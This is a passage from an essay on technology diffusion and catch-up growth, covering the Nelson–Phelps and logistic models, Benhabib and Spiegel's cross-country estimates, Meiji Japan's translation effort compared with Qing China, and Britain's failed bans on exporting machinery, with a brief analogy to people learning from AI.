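The two versions give almost the same result near the frontier. At 90% of the frontier, with $c$ at 4%, diffusion adds 0.44 percentage points of growth in the Nelson–Phelps version and 0.40 in the logistic one. At 10% of the frontier, it adds 36 and 3.6 points respectively. In the logistic version, diffusion never adds more than $c$, however far behind the follower is. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that distant technologies are harder to adopt, perhaps because, as in Basu and Weil's model, they do not suit a country with little capital. Another justification comes from the study of epidemics. If people pick up a method through contact with its users, it spreads slowly while users are few.

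The ceiling creates a threshold. The ratio $A/T$ changes at the follower's growth rate minus the leader's, which is

$$g + c\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right) - \lambda.$$

Setting this to zero gives the long-run ratio

$$\frac{A}{T} = \frac{g + c - \lambda}{c},$$

and this is positive only if $g + c$ is greater than $\lambda$. If $g + c$ is smaller, the follower grows more slowly than the leader at every distance, even with the full benefit of backwardness, and the ratio shrinks towards zero. For a follower that invents nothing ($g = 0$) and has $c$ at 4%, the ratio settles at one half when the frontier grows 2% a year. When the frontier grows 20%, the follower falls behind without limit.

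The table starts such a follower at half the frontier and applies both versions for 25 years.

| Version | Frontier growth | Share of frontier after 25 years | Long-run share | Follower's own level after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson–Phelps | 2% | 63% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Nelson–Phelps | 20% | 17% | 17% | 50 |
| Logistic | 2% | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Logistic | 20% | 0.8% | 0 | 2.4 |

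It would take good data to tell the Nelson–Phelps and logistic versions apart when the frontier advances slowly. But when it advances quickly, the follower's output grows fiftyfold in the Nelson–Phelps version and a little more than doubles in the logistic one.

### Which version fits the record

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the Nelson–Phelps and logistic versions on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain. They measured absorptive capacity by the average years of schooling of people over 25. Their equation contained a number $s$ that sets how the boost changes with distance. A value of −1 gives the Nelson–Phelps version and a value of 1 gives the logistic. A threshold can exist only if $s$ is above zero, because only then does the boost have a ceiling.

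The data favoured the logistic version. The main estimate of $s$ was 2.3, with a standard error of 1.4. This is more than two standard errors from −1, so the Nelson–Phelps form fits poorly. But the estimate is significantly above zero only at the 10% level, which is weak support for a threshold. When Benhabib and Spiegel used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, $s$ was close to 1, and they could no longer rule out zero. They also got mixed results when they added geography, life expectancy and openness to trade.

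Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred estimate put the threshold for 1960 at 1.78 years of schooling. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Of the other 57 countries, which include the United States, 44 had faster growth. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Benhabib and Spiegel had fitted the threshold to the same growth figures, and they do not call it a formal test. Other versions of their estimate put the threshold between 1.3 and 2.75 years.

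By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, because Americans had more schooling and, in the model, a better-educated leader innovates faster. Only four countries were still below it: Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger. Most of the world had passed the threshold by sending children to primary school, even as it rose. But it rose by only about two months of schooling in 35 years, and the sample doesn't show what happens to followers when the leader's growth becomes ten times faster.

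### Why countries might sort into groups

Benhabib and Spiegel assume the ceiling in their equation. *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation* (Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, 2004) derives it from an account of how firms do research. A country cannot adopt a foreign technology unchanged, because local conditions differ and much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it only through practice and contact. The copier has to rework the technology, so every act of copying requires a small innovation.

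In their model, as a country falls further behind, each successful adoption brings a bigger jump, because it lifts a firm all the way to the frontier, but successes become rarer. The skill needed to master a frontier technology rises with the frontier, while the skills of a country's innovators depend on how advanced the country already is, since teachers, laboratories and workplaces can pass on only what they have. The growing difficulty offsets the bigger jumps, so the boost to growth from being behind has a ceiling. Their equation for a follower's growth is the logistic one with $g$ at zero, apart from a small correction for working in discrete periods. The ceiling $c$ becomes a measure of the country's competitiveness, which combines schooling, the incentives to save and to innovate, and the quality of its institutions. If $c$ is at least as high as the frontier's growth rate, the country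 ends up growing as fast as the frontier. Otherwise, its growth settles at $c$.

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes then add the arrival, in the nineteenth century, of modern research and development, with its laboratories and trained scientists. It is a more productive way to innovate, but it requires a minimum level of skill that rises with the frontier. The leading countries have that skill at once, and the frontier advances faster. Countries without it keep adapting foreign technology by older methods and fall further behind. Some stabilise at a lower share of the frontier, while the share of the least competitive tends to zero. Economists call the resulting groups convergence clubs. Countries in the same club come to grow at the same rate as each other, but not at the same rate as countries outside it.

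Even the countries in the stagnating group gain in absolute terms. They grow faster than they would have if nobody had invented modern research, because they still copy some technology. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes cite Maddison's estimate that income per head in Africa, the poorest region, rose 60% between 1950 and 1998, while its gap with the richest countries widened.

In this model, a country just short of the minimum skill can qualify by improving its schools quickly. If it waits, it falls further behind and the same reform is no longer enough, so two countries with identical policies can end up in different clubs because one acted later. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call the period when the reform would still work a window of opportunity. Once it has closed, the country needs a "big push" and has to do better than the leaders for a time just to join them.

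The model leaves out trade and capital, and Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes designed it to reproduce a divergence they already knew had happened, so the fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. Other economists keep a limit on how far a country can fall behind. In the framework of Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate. Poor education, bad institutions or unsuitable technology leave a country further behind the frontier but don't lower its long-run growth. As in Nelson and Phelps, adoption gets cheaper without limit as a country falls behind, so it eventually grows fast enough to stop falling further. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson point out that the distribution of income between countries has been largely stable since the 1950s.

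That is a fair point against runaway divergence, but it isn't decisive, because the two views predict nearly the same thing for a long time when the frontier moves slowly. If the frontier grows 2% a year and a country can grow no faster than 1.5%, the country takes about 140 years to lose half its relative position. In seventy years of data, the drift would be modest, and a bad decade or a commodity boom could easily hide it.

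Economists also disagree about what drives catch-up. In Nelson and Phelps's model, education sets its speed. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models both technology from abroad and skills built at home, and in it too a country can either keep pace or stagnate. When the model is given realistic numbers, policies that let in more foreign technology speed up growth much more than education subsidies do.

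### From copying to inventing

In every version so far, a follower that only copies stays behind a moving leader. With Benhabib and Spiegel's $g$ in the equation, the long-run ratio reaches 1 in both versions only when $g$ equals $\lambda$, so to close the gap completely the follower must be able to invent as fast as the leader does. A country that has caught up has nobody left to copy. It therefore has to shift from copying to inventing at some point on the way up, and the two may need different institutions.

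Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) argue in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* that the best growth strategy for a country depends on its distance from the technological frontier. Far from the frontier, a country benefits from investing heavily in existing firms and keeping experienced managers, because copying technology takes scale and experience. Close to the frontier, it matters more to pick the right people and drop the wrong ones, which calls for younger firms, shorter relationships between firms and managers, and more competition.

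The same economists give the arithmetic in *Vertical Integration and Distance to Frontier* (2002). A country's technology next year has a copied part, proportional to the frontier, and a home-grown part, proportional to what the country already has. If $a$ is its present share of the frontier, its share next year is

$$\frac{\eta + \gamma a}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $\eta$ measures copying and $\gamma$ measures building on its own technology. To take invented numbers, suppose that institutions suited to copying give $\eta = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, that institutions suited to inventing give 0.03 and 0.98, and that the frontier grows 2% a year. Below half the frontier the copying institutions produce faster progress, and above half the inventing ones do. A country that never switches stalls at two thirds of the frontier. One that switches goes on to three quarters.

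A country may abandon the copying strategy too early or too late. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti show that a poor country may abandon it too early, so subsidies or limits on competition can help for a while. But in the 2002 version of the paper, firms that profit from these policies can bribe politicians to keep them in place, and the country may then never converge.

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that French planning and Italian state-owned companies worked well in postwar Europe while the task was to install technology whose value others had already proved. They suited the computer revolution badly because nobody could plan which products would succeed, and southern Europe went through what people there often call two lost decades. Frey notes that Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and that about two thirds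 of Japan's industrial research went into improving processes rather than creating products. That emphasis became a handicap when the most important innovation moved to software.

A slowdown near the frontier is weak evidence for this account on its own, because Nelson and Phelps's equation predicts one even if institutions don't fail. Japan's later slide is better evidence, because a follower with a constant $\varphi$ would have held its position relative to a frontier that advanced at a steady rate. Either the frontier sped up, or Japan became worse at learning from it or adding to it. But Japan's ageing population also explains some of the fall in its relative income per head.

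### Reading the equations for people and AI

Nobody has estimated these equations for people learning from AI, so applying them there is only an analogy. $T$ would be what the best AI can do, $A$ what people can do, $\lambda$ how fast AI improves, $c$ (or $\varphi$) how fast people learn from it, and $g$ the progress people would make without it. Since ability has no agreed scale, the useful conclusions are about direction rather than size.

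A faster-growing frontier lowers the follower's level as a share of the frontier's in every version. This holds even if people learn from AI as efficiently as South Korea learned from the United States, because the long-run gap depends on the learning rate relative to the frontier's growth. Slowing the frontier would therefore narrow the gap, just as faster learning would, and if the frontier stopped, the follower would eventually catch up in both versions.

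Whether the gap stops growing depends on which version of the model holds. In the Nelson–Phelps version it does, because the follower's growth rises until it matches the leader's. If the frontier grew 20% a year, people's abilities would have to double about every three and a half years, indefinitely. An economy could conceivably manage that by installing better machines. An unaided person learning at the usual human pace almost certainly could not, so a ceiling on the learning rate seems the more natural assumption for unaided people. It is more plausible that the gap would stop growing for people working with AI, because their output rises as the AI improves.

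A more capable AI may also be a better teacher, in which case $c$ would rise with the frontier. None of these models allows for this, since in all of them the follower's own schooling or institutions fix its capacity to learn. How much better teaching would help depends on the model. In the Nelson–Phelps version any improvement helps, and doubling the learning rate from 4% to 8% against a 20% frontier raises people's long-run share from one sixth to two sevenths. In the logistic version the same doubling only slows the fall in that share, and better teaching would change the long-run outcome only if it raised $g + c$ above 20%.

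Early experience will probably not settle which version is right. The two are nearly identical when the follower is close to the frontier, so if people learn quickly from an AI slightly better than they are, that will tell us little about how they would learn from one far ahead.

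## Why did Meiji Japan catch up when Qing China did not?

The equations for catch-up use a single number for how fast a follower learns, and the government of Meiji Japan (1868–1912) set out to raise that rate. China under the Qing, its last imperial dynasty, is a useful comparison because both countries were poor and mostly agricultural, Western navies forced both to open their ports, and educated people in both could read Chinese characters. Studying them together also reduces the bias of looking only at successes, although two countries are still a very small sample.

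By 1912 Japan had begun to converge on Western incomes and had come close to the leader in some industries, above all cotton spinning, but even in 1950 its income per head was only about a fifth of the American level. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) cites recent estimates that Japan began to gain on Britain in income per head only around 1890. That was more than thirty years after it opened to trade, and the delay needs explaining as much as the success does.

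### Thirty years without much to show

Japan had been nearly closed to foreigners for over two centuries when the United States forced it to admit them in 1854 and to trade with the West in 1858. The shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, had seen Britain defeat China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and some of its senior members expected Japan to be attacked next. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, it set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile dictionaries and translate foreign works. Rival nobles overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and ruled in the emperor's name, a change known as the Meiji Restoration. In their founding statement, the Charter Oath, they promised to seek knowledge "throughout the world".

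In 1871 the new government sent around a hundred officials and students abroad for two years on the Iwakura Mission, and it paid for many others to study overseas. It hired about 2,400 foreigners, who supplied 9,506 person-years of teaching and advice. More than half of that time went to schools and colleges or to the ministries building railways, telegraphs and waterworks. One purchasing agent had urged Japan to bring home a foreign instructor, whom he called a "live machine", with each machine it bought. In 1871 the government also founded the Imperial College of Engineering under Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer. Its students learned in English from British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The government made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872, although many parents saw no use in it and kept their children at home.

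For years these reforms had little effect on what Japan sold abroad. Most of the important ones were in place by 1875, but manufactures stayed at about a quarter of exports from 1868 to 1883. Income per head grew about 0.6% a year. The share of manufactures in exports then rose to around 60% by 1896 and stayed there until the Second World War.

The government's attempts to start a modern cotton-spinning industry went badly. From 1878 it built model mills, and it bought British spinning machines and resold them to private owners at a discount and on easy credit. Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, found that domestic yarn output was still negligible in 1885. That year the manager of one subsidised mill told the spinners' association that they had "almost completely failed to deliver any progress". The government withdrew its support in 1886. Output took off within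 a few years and passed imports in 1890, and almost all the later growth came from new private mills.

### A language without the words

Juhász and colleagues think the growth came late because, until the 1880s, people who read only Japanese had almost nothing to read about modern industry. They searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on agriculture, commerce, industry and technology, leaving out medicine and pure science. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Somebody who read only Arabic could choose from 71. The counts depend on what libraries kept, and the figure for English is probably too low, because security measures after a cyber attack kept the researchers from searching the British Library.

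Translating a manual from English into French is fairly easy because both languages build technical words from the same Greek and Latin roots. Japanese had no words for the railway, the steam engine or the telegraph. Translators could have spelled out the foreign sounds, but readers would not have understood a page full of such spellings. They could also have invented words, but if each translator had invented different ones, readers could not have carried what they learned from one book to the next.

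Government translators chose to build new words from Chinese characters, which every literate Japanese person knew. In 1866, Fukuzawa Yukichi joined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, the telegraph. Dictionaries then standardized the vocabulary. The reformer Sakuma Shozan had hoped that dictionaries would let people "read barbarian books as they read their own language". The Institute of Barbarian Books published the first English–Japanese one in 1862 in only 200 copies and reprinted it in much larger numbers in 1866. An 1871 dictionary had two to three times as many words and far more technical vocabulary.

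The largest modern dictionary of Japanese records the first known use of each word, so Juhász and colleagues counted new words year by year. Before the 1860s about 100 appeared each year. The rate rose to around 500 after the first dictionary and to more than 1,000 after the 1871 one. Contact with the machines themselves had much less effect. The rate hardly changed for most of the decade after the Americans brought a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854.

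Between 1500 and 1860, Japanese translators translated only eight Western technical books. By 1900 they had translated 608. The total number of technical books in Japanese, which had been doubling every 44 years, began to double every eight. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870. If the library's labels are right, Japanese authors wrote most of these themselves rather than translating them.

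Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work, since a competitor could paraphrase a translation and sell the result. In Gerschenkron's account, latecomer states raised the capital that private investors could not, but the Japanese state also had to supply a technical vocabulary.

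### Did the books cause the growth?

Books and manufactured exports both increased in the 1880s, but so did other things, so Juhász and colleagues asked whether growth was fastest in the industries that had the most to learn from British inventions.

To estimate how much each industry could learn, they compared two sets of English texts: 460 technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and the summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of words and two-word phrases with the frequency of each, giving more weight to terms that few of the texts used. If $p$ is the list for the patents and $m_i$ the list for the manuals of industry $i$, the industry's "British Patent Relevance" is

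$$\text{BPR}_i = \frac{p \cdot m_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m_i\rVert}.$$

The numerator is large when the same terms are frequent in both texts, and the denominator removes the effect of length. The score is 0 if the texts share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, because its manuals and the patents both discuss spinning machinery. Lead and spices scored lowest, at 0.007. The calculation uses no Japanese data, which matters because translators may have chosen books for industries that were already doing well, and a score based on their choices would have confused cause and effect.

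Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, a Japanese industry with a score one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. Over 25 years, those differences would make exports more than fifteen times as large and productivity about a third higher than otherwise. Exports could grow so much more than productivity because many of these industries exported almost nothing at the start, and buyers may switch suppliers for a small difference in cost. But the two estimates are not independent, because Juhász and colleagues inferred productivity from trade figures instead of measuring it in factories. The score also explains only about 11% of the variation in export growth between Japanese industries.

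Industries with high scores may have been growing quickly everywhere, so Juhász and colleagues ran the same analysis on 36 other countries and colonies. The table shows the change in annual export growth associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Exporters | Change in annual export growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 |
| All other regions | −3.0 |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 |
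| Regions speaking other languages, except Japan | −7.0 |

Outside Japan and the four languages, the industries with the most to learn from Britain fell behind. The regions that spoke the four languages did 7.8 points better than those without technical books, but that only brings them to about zero, so Juhász and colleagues are generous in describing them as similar to Japan. They suggest that Japan gained more because it started late and had more left to learn from old British patents. Japan is also the only country outside the West in these data that built up a large technical literature, so anything else peculiar to Japan could produce the same pattern.

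The study compares Japan with itself at different dates. From 1875 to 1880, exports grew more slowly in industries with high scores, just as in the rest of Asia. From 1875 to 1890 there was no clear relation between scores and export growth, and by 1895 the relation was strongly positive. Culture, geography and literacy inherited from before 1868 cannot have changed that quickly, and neither the opening to trade nor the Restoration happened at the right time to explain the shift. This is the study's best evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of books, because engineers trained since 1871 were also taking charge of factories in the 1880s. The result holds when the textile industry is left out, so cotton alone does not explain it, but this does not rule out the effect of engineers, who worked in other industries too.

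Juhász and colleagues conclude that technical knowledge in a country's own language was necessary for industrialising but not sufficient. To show that it was not sufficient, they point to China after 1949. The number of technical books there rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per head in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and sustained growth began only after 1976. They blame Mao's policies, including the Great Leap Forward. It is harder to show that such knowledge was necessary. A country that industrialised without such books would refute the claim, but Japan was the only non-Western country that industrialised in the Meiji period.

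### What engineers knew that books left out

Juhász and colleagues agree that books were not enough, since nobody can write down every movement of a master spinner's hands. Braguinsky's history of the cotton mills gives a better idea of how much the books left out. He traced the technical knowledge to particular people at 73 of the 93 spinning firms he lists as operating before 1899.

One of these was Ishikawa Masatatsu, whose case Juhász and colleagues use to show what a hindrance it was not to have books in Japanese. Ishikawa had studied Dutch, and apparently artillery, and advised the lord of Satsuma, a domain in the far south. When the lord showed him an English book on cotton spinning, Ishikawa had to send it to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which took a year. Japan's first mechanised mill opened in Satsuma in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

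The Meiji government then made Ishikawa its expert on spinning. He or his associates guided ten of the seventeen state-backed mills that opened between 1882 and 1885. Braguinsky compared these ten with other state-backed mills, month by month from 1883 to 1886. Ishikawa's mills produced about 25% less per spindle and 10% less per worker, and their total factor productivity was about 16% lower. Most of them ran on water power, which limited where they could be built and left them short of power in some seasons. Ishikawa had also recommended machines whose rollers suited American cotton, not the shorter-fibred Japanese cotton the mills used.

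The first successful mill instead relied on training in an English mill and help from an English machine maker. Shibusawa Eiichi, a banker who had left the Ministry of Finance, persuaded Yamanobe Takeo, a young acquaintance studying the economics of insurance in London, to become a cotton engineer. Yamanobe took some engineering classes and then worked regular shifts beside the spinners in a Blackburn mill for less than a year. Knowing how little he had learned, he brought over William Nield, a veteran engineer from the machine makers Platt Brothers of Oldham, to install the machines, which Platt Brothers adapted to Japanese cotton. One of Nield's Japanese assistants remembered him as precise and "a very good teacher", and said that people with "half-baked knowledge" had guided the building of the earlier mills. Shibusawa's Osaka Spinning Company opened in 1883, and by 1886 it was making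 more than 46% of Japan's cotton yarn.

Other mills copied it, but some things were easier to copy than others. Around 1887, three Japanese engineers training in England decided to order ring spinning frames in place of the older mules. Almost every new mill soon did the same, since it only had to place the same order with the same trading company. Replacing short Japanese and Chinese cotton with longer Indian and American fibres was harder, because each mill had to work out its own mixture. In 1893, the share of Indian and American cotton was more than twice as high in mills that relied on college-educated engineers as in the others. These mills were also more productive and more profitable. By 1898 the others had caught up in productivity, but the mills with college-educated engineers were on average more than two and a half times as large.

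Braguinsky's evidence is observational, so better-financed firms may have been the ones able to hire the few graduates, and their money would then explain some of their success. The engineers had also read British manuals at college, so Juhász and colleagues can cite the same results in support of their own account. Several large mills taught their workers from translated Platt Brothers catalogues. Ishikawa's failure isn't a fair test of learning from books, since he depended on a Dutch translation and had no training in the industry. The mills do show that a reader without practice may not notice that a machine is wrong for the local cotton, while someone who has worked with such machines probably will.

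American dye makers had a similar experience after the First World War. They had full access to the German patents but could not close the gap with German firms until Du Pont recruited leading German chemists, according to research that Braguinsky cites.

### What the Qing tried

China also set out to learn from the West. After losing two wars against Britain, Qing officials began a programme they called self-strengthening. They opened a school of foreign languages in Beijing in 1862 and the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865. The arsenal made guns and ships, and from 1868 it had a translation department, where the Englishman John Fryer put foreign texts into spoken Chinese, sentence by sentence, and a Chinese scholar wrote them down in literary prose. By 1880 the department had published about a hundred works. French engineers ran a navy yard at Fuzhou, and from 1872 the government sent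 120 boys to school in New England.

Like Japan, China had translators, foreign experts and students abroad, but its effort was much smaller and mostly military, and it depended on a few provincial governors. In 1881 the court recalled the boys it had sent to study in America, before most of them had finished. China did not introduce mass schooling alongside its arsenals, so few people outside the educated elite could have used the translations. In 1880 China may not have been far behind Japan in the number of Western technical works it had translated, though the lists cover different subjects. Japan then translated hundreds more.

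The economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around the world in 1910. By his figures, which Juhász and colleagues quote, Japanese spinning mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as British ones, and Japanese weaving mills 98%. The Chinese figures were 79% and 66%. Output per unit of capital can make mills in a country with cheap labour look more productive than they are, because a mill can get more from each machine by putting more workers on it, and Japanese mills deliberately used many workers. Labour was cheap in China too, so its lower figures are more informative than Japan's high ones.

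### Why the two governments responded differently

Japan caught up partly because its government raised far more money. Its land tax reform of 1873 replaced a tax on the harvest with one on the value of land, and by 1884 the government was collecting about eight times as much tax per head as China's. Japan spent 11% of its budget on education in 1880. Matching that spending per head would have taken close to nine tenths of the Qing government's revenue. On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, an essay based on an interview with the economic historian Debin Ma, explains that Qing emperors had kept taxes low to preserve stability. Ma calculates that a Chinese peasant could earn a year's taxes in about two days, compared with 17 to 20 days in Britain.

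But Japan had chosen to tax more. The idea of the land tax came from Kanda Takahira, an official who had translated a book on Western economics. A full explanation has to include why Japan's leaders were willing to remake their state in the 1870s and China's were not, and there are several competing accounts of this.

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, attribute the difference to size. They argue that a foreign threat gives a small state a clear reason to centralise and modernise but places conflicting demands on a large one. Korea is a difficult case for this theory. It was smaller than Japan, faced threats from several powers and already had a centralised government, but it did not modernise in time and became a Japanese colony in 1910. In the theory's defence, Korea opened its ports only in 1876 and so had less time than Japan.

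Ma and Rubin (2024) argue in *Ideology and economic change* that a country adopts foreign ways less readily when they are far from its own beliefs and when power is centralised. People can see that a foreign society is successful without knowing which of its features made it successful. Japan's reformers, for example, copied Western dress along with Western schools. Decentralised rulers face more competition and respond faster to shocks, and Japan before 1868 was divided into many domains. The Qing slogan was to keep Chinese learning as the basis and use Western learning for practical purposes. On this account, Chinese leaders could explain away defeats by Europeans but not the defeat by Japan in 1894–95, and they turned to Japan's reforms as a model only after that defeat.

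The timing fits the theory, and Japan's success had made the next step easier for China. Thousands of Chinese students went to Japan after 1895, and Chinese adopted many words that Japanese translators had coined from Chinese characters. However, the Qing had already lost to Britain in 1842, to Britain and France in 1860, and to France in 1885. If we judge which defeats a ruling ideology can explain away only by what happened afterwards, the theory will fit any history.

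In *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, a working paper of March 2026 written with the economist Weiwen Yin, Ma and Rubin replace ideology with two kinds of knowledge as an explanation. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works, such as why steam expands, and prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, such as how to cast a cannon. Political centralisation remains the other main factor. The distinction between kinds of knowledge seems to fit, since arsenals mostly need instructions, while the Japanese college taught mechanics and also sent its students to work. But Ma and Rubin have now explained the same divergence in two ways, which suggests that the history of two countries is weak evidence for choosing between theories.

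The argument about centralisation has better support, because it also helps explain what happened inside Japan. The Satsuma domain built its own experimental factories and sent a mission to England in 1865, against the central government's rules, and some of its machines and experts later passed to the Meiji state. Ma describes this as experimentation under fragmentation. But fragmentation alone would not have produced the schools, the dictionaries or the land tax, which all needed a government that could act for the whole country. Japan had the domains first and a strong central government later. Qing China also does not seem to have been simply too centralised to experiment, since provincial governors ran the arsenals.

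Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, propose that countries used to weakness copy foreign practices sooner than countries used to dominance. China had long been the dominant power in its region, while Japan had borrowed from it for more than a thousand years. That history may well have made it easier for Japan to accept borrowing again, but by the same reasoning Korea, another habitual borrower, should also have reformed early, and it did not.

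I put more weight on the scale of the two efforts than on any single theory of why they differed. The Qing tried nearly every method that Japan used, but they spent a fraction as much, for fewer years, and could not have paid for more without a tax reform. It is still unsettled why Japan's leaders made that reform and China's did not.

### What Japan had to learn with

Japanese learners could read. In 1874, before the new schools had much effect, 40% of eligible boys and 15% of eligible girls attended school. By 1890, 91% and 72% did, and the curriculum gave at least 40% of class time to scientific subjects. In all but one of the 47 prefectures, more than 90% of the conscripts the army tested in 1909 could write a formal letter. Ordinary Chinese people may not have been far behind in basic skills. Ma studied how accurately people reported their ages, a common proxy for numeracy, and found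 that late nineteenth-century China was closer to Western Europe than to India or Turkey. Abramovitz's social capability therefore has to include a government able to pay for schools and translators, as well as a population able to learn.

Japan also had foreigners willing to sell it machinery. Britain had once banned the export of textile machinery, but by the 1860s Platt Brothers was supplying Satsuma. The firm later redesigned machines for its Japanese customers and sent them engineers. It made money on every mill it equipped, even though those mills would take business from British spinners.

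The teachers and learners were also both human. Yamanobe learned to run a mill by standing beside people who ran one, and in less than a year he knew enough to recognise what he still lacked. Nield could teach his assistants because he had learned the work himself, at a human pace and with human hands. The translators had the same advantage. Their readers lacked only a word for the telegraph, and once somebody had explained what it did, a reader in Osaka could understand it as well as a reader in London.

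People learning from AI could have the literacy, the money and perhaps a willing seller. They would not have someone like Nield, because no AI system learned its skills the way a human apprentice does. People may be able to study whatever such a system can put into words or proofs, much as Japanese engineers studied British manuals. The experience of the mills suggests that this would get them only part of the way, since Japan had to learn the rest from people.

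## Can a leader stop its technology from spreading?

Japan could buy spinning machines from Platt Brothers only because Parliament had lifted its ban on exporting them. Denial is a leader's attempt to keep its technology from a follower. The argument that humans can catch up with AI assumes that denial fails or that nobody tries it. Governments and companies have tried it many times, and followers have usually obtained the technology some years later. It is much harder to tell how much of the delay came from denial and how much from the follower's own difficulties.

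### Britain's machines and the people who ran them

In the 1690s Parliament banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists ten later acts, the last from 1799. Together they banned recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad and exporting textile machinery or the tools of trades such as metalworking, glassmaking and pottery.

Workers left anyway. In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported, according to Hansard, that "many able and intelligent artisans" had gone abroad and that hardly any law could stop one determined to leave. Clark (2002), in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000*, cites an estimate that up to 1,400 British artisans were in France alone by then.

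The best known of these emigrants is Samuel Slater, who had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine, the water frame. In 1789 he memorized the details of the machine and sailed for America posing as a farmer. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already had machines based on Arkwright's design, but according to the New England Historical Society he couldn't get them to work. Slater started up a mill for him in December 1790. By 1810 the United States had 61 cotton mills, and the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City* credits mechanics and workers trained under Slater with much of that growth.

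Two decades later, drawings were more useful because the United States had mechanics who could build from them. Brown had lacked such mechanics in 1789. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1811 and secretly sketched their power machinery. Paul Moody, an experienced American mechanic, copied the machines and improved them, according to Macmillan's history textbook.

Machines also left Britain despite a ban on exporting them. In August 1843 William Gladstone, then in charge of trade policy, moved the ban's repeal. Hansard reports that he told the Commons customs officers had thought the law unenforceable for nearly twenty years. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Officers could seize only some of the parts, which were worthless without the rest, so the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum. Charles Babbage, in a passage republished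 by HackerNoon, cites an engineer's evidence that insurance against the risk of exporting banned machinery cost 30 to 40 per cent.

Clark collected the earliest recorded use of each machine in other countries. Earlier uses may have left no record.

| Machine | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 | 1782 | 1775 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1783 | 1789 |
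| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1800 | 1799 | 1789 |
| Watt steam engine | 1775 | 1778 | 1791 | 1803 |
| Railway | 1825 | 1832 | 1835 | 1830 |

The spinning machines took between 4 and 21 years to reach these countries. Clark writes that nobody knows how much of that delay was due to the law, and the Watt engine is a reason to doubt that much of it was. Its makers sold it openly to foreign customers, yet it took 28 years to reach the United States, longer than any of the spinning machines, though it reached France sooner than they did. Jeremy, who did more than anyone to reconstruct the policy from government records, came to see the trade's own secretiveness, rather than the law, as the greatest barrier (*The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*).

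Gladstone also calculated how little the ban was worth by 1843. Foreign manufacturers had once paid about 50% more than British ones for machinery because they had to smuggle it, but they could now buy equally good Belgian machines for 20 to 30% more than the British price. If British machines could be exported legally, transport would add about 10% to their price and foreign import duty another 10 to 15%, so repeal would save foreign manufacturers only 5 to 10% on a machine. Machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, so the ban raised their costs by only 0.25 to 0.5%.

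Gladstone was arguing for repeal, and his figures came partly from machine makers who wanted it. His calculation also applies only to years when foreigners could buy good machines elsewhere. In the 1780s, when only Britain had such machines, the ban could have harmed a country trying to catch up much more.

Britain's ban on machinery exports also helped Belgium become a competitor, which made the ban pointless. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had gone to Belgium only because the law stopped him from ordering from England. The effect reversed where Britain relaxed the ban, and Zurich gave up making cotton machinery because it could not compete with Lancashire.

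Britain's Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate in 1824 but did not lift its restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. In between, the Board of Trade licensed some machines for export and refused others. A critic recorded in Hansard in 1826 complained that this arrangement encouraged "the emigration of our most useful machinists", since workers could now leave while the machines they made were still restricted. British cotton manufacturers wanted to keep machines from their foreign rivals, but British machine makers wanted to sell to those rivals.

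### Trade terms and colonial rule

A leader that lets its machines be exported can still obstruct a follower through the rules of trade. In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) argues that Britain and the United States built up their industries with high tariffs and state support. Once they were ahead, he argues, they pressed free trade on poorer countries and so denied them the policies they had used themselves. Britain had gone further in its American colonies, where it banned new mills for rolling and slitting iron.

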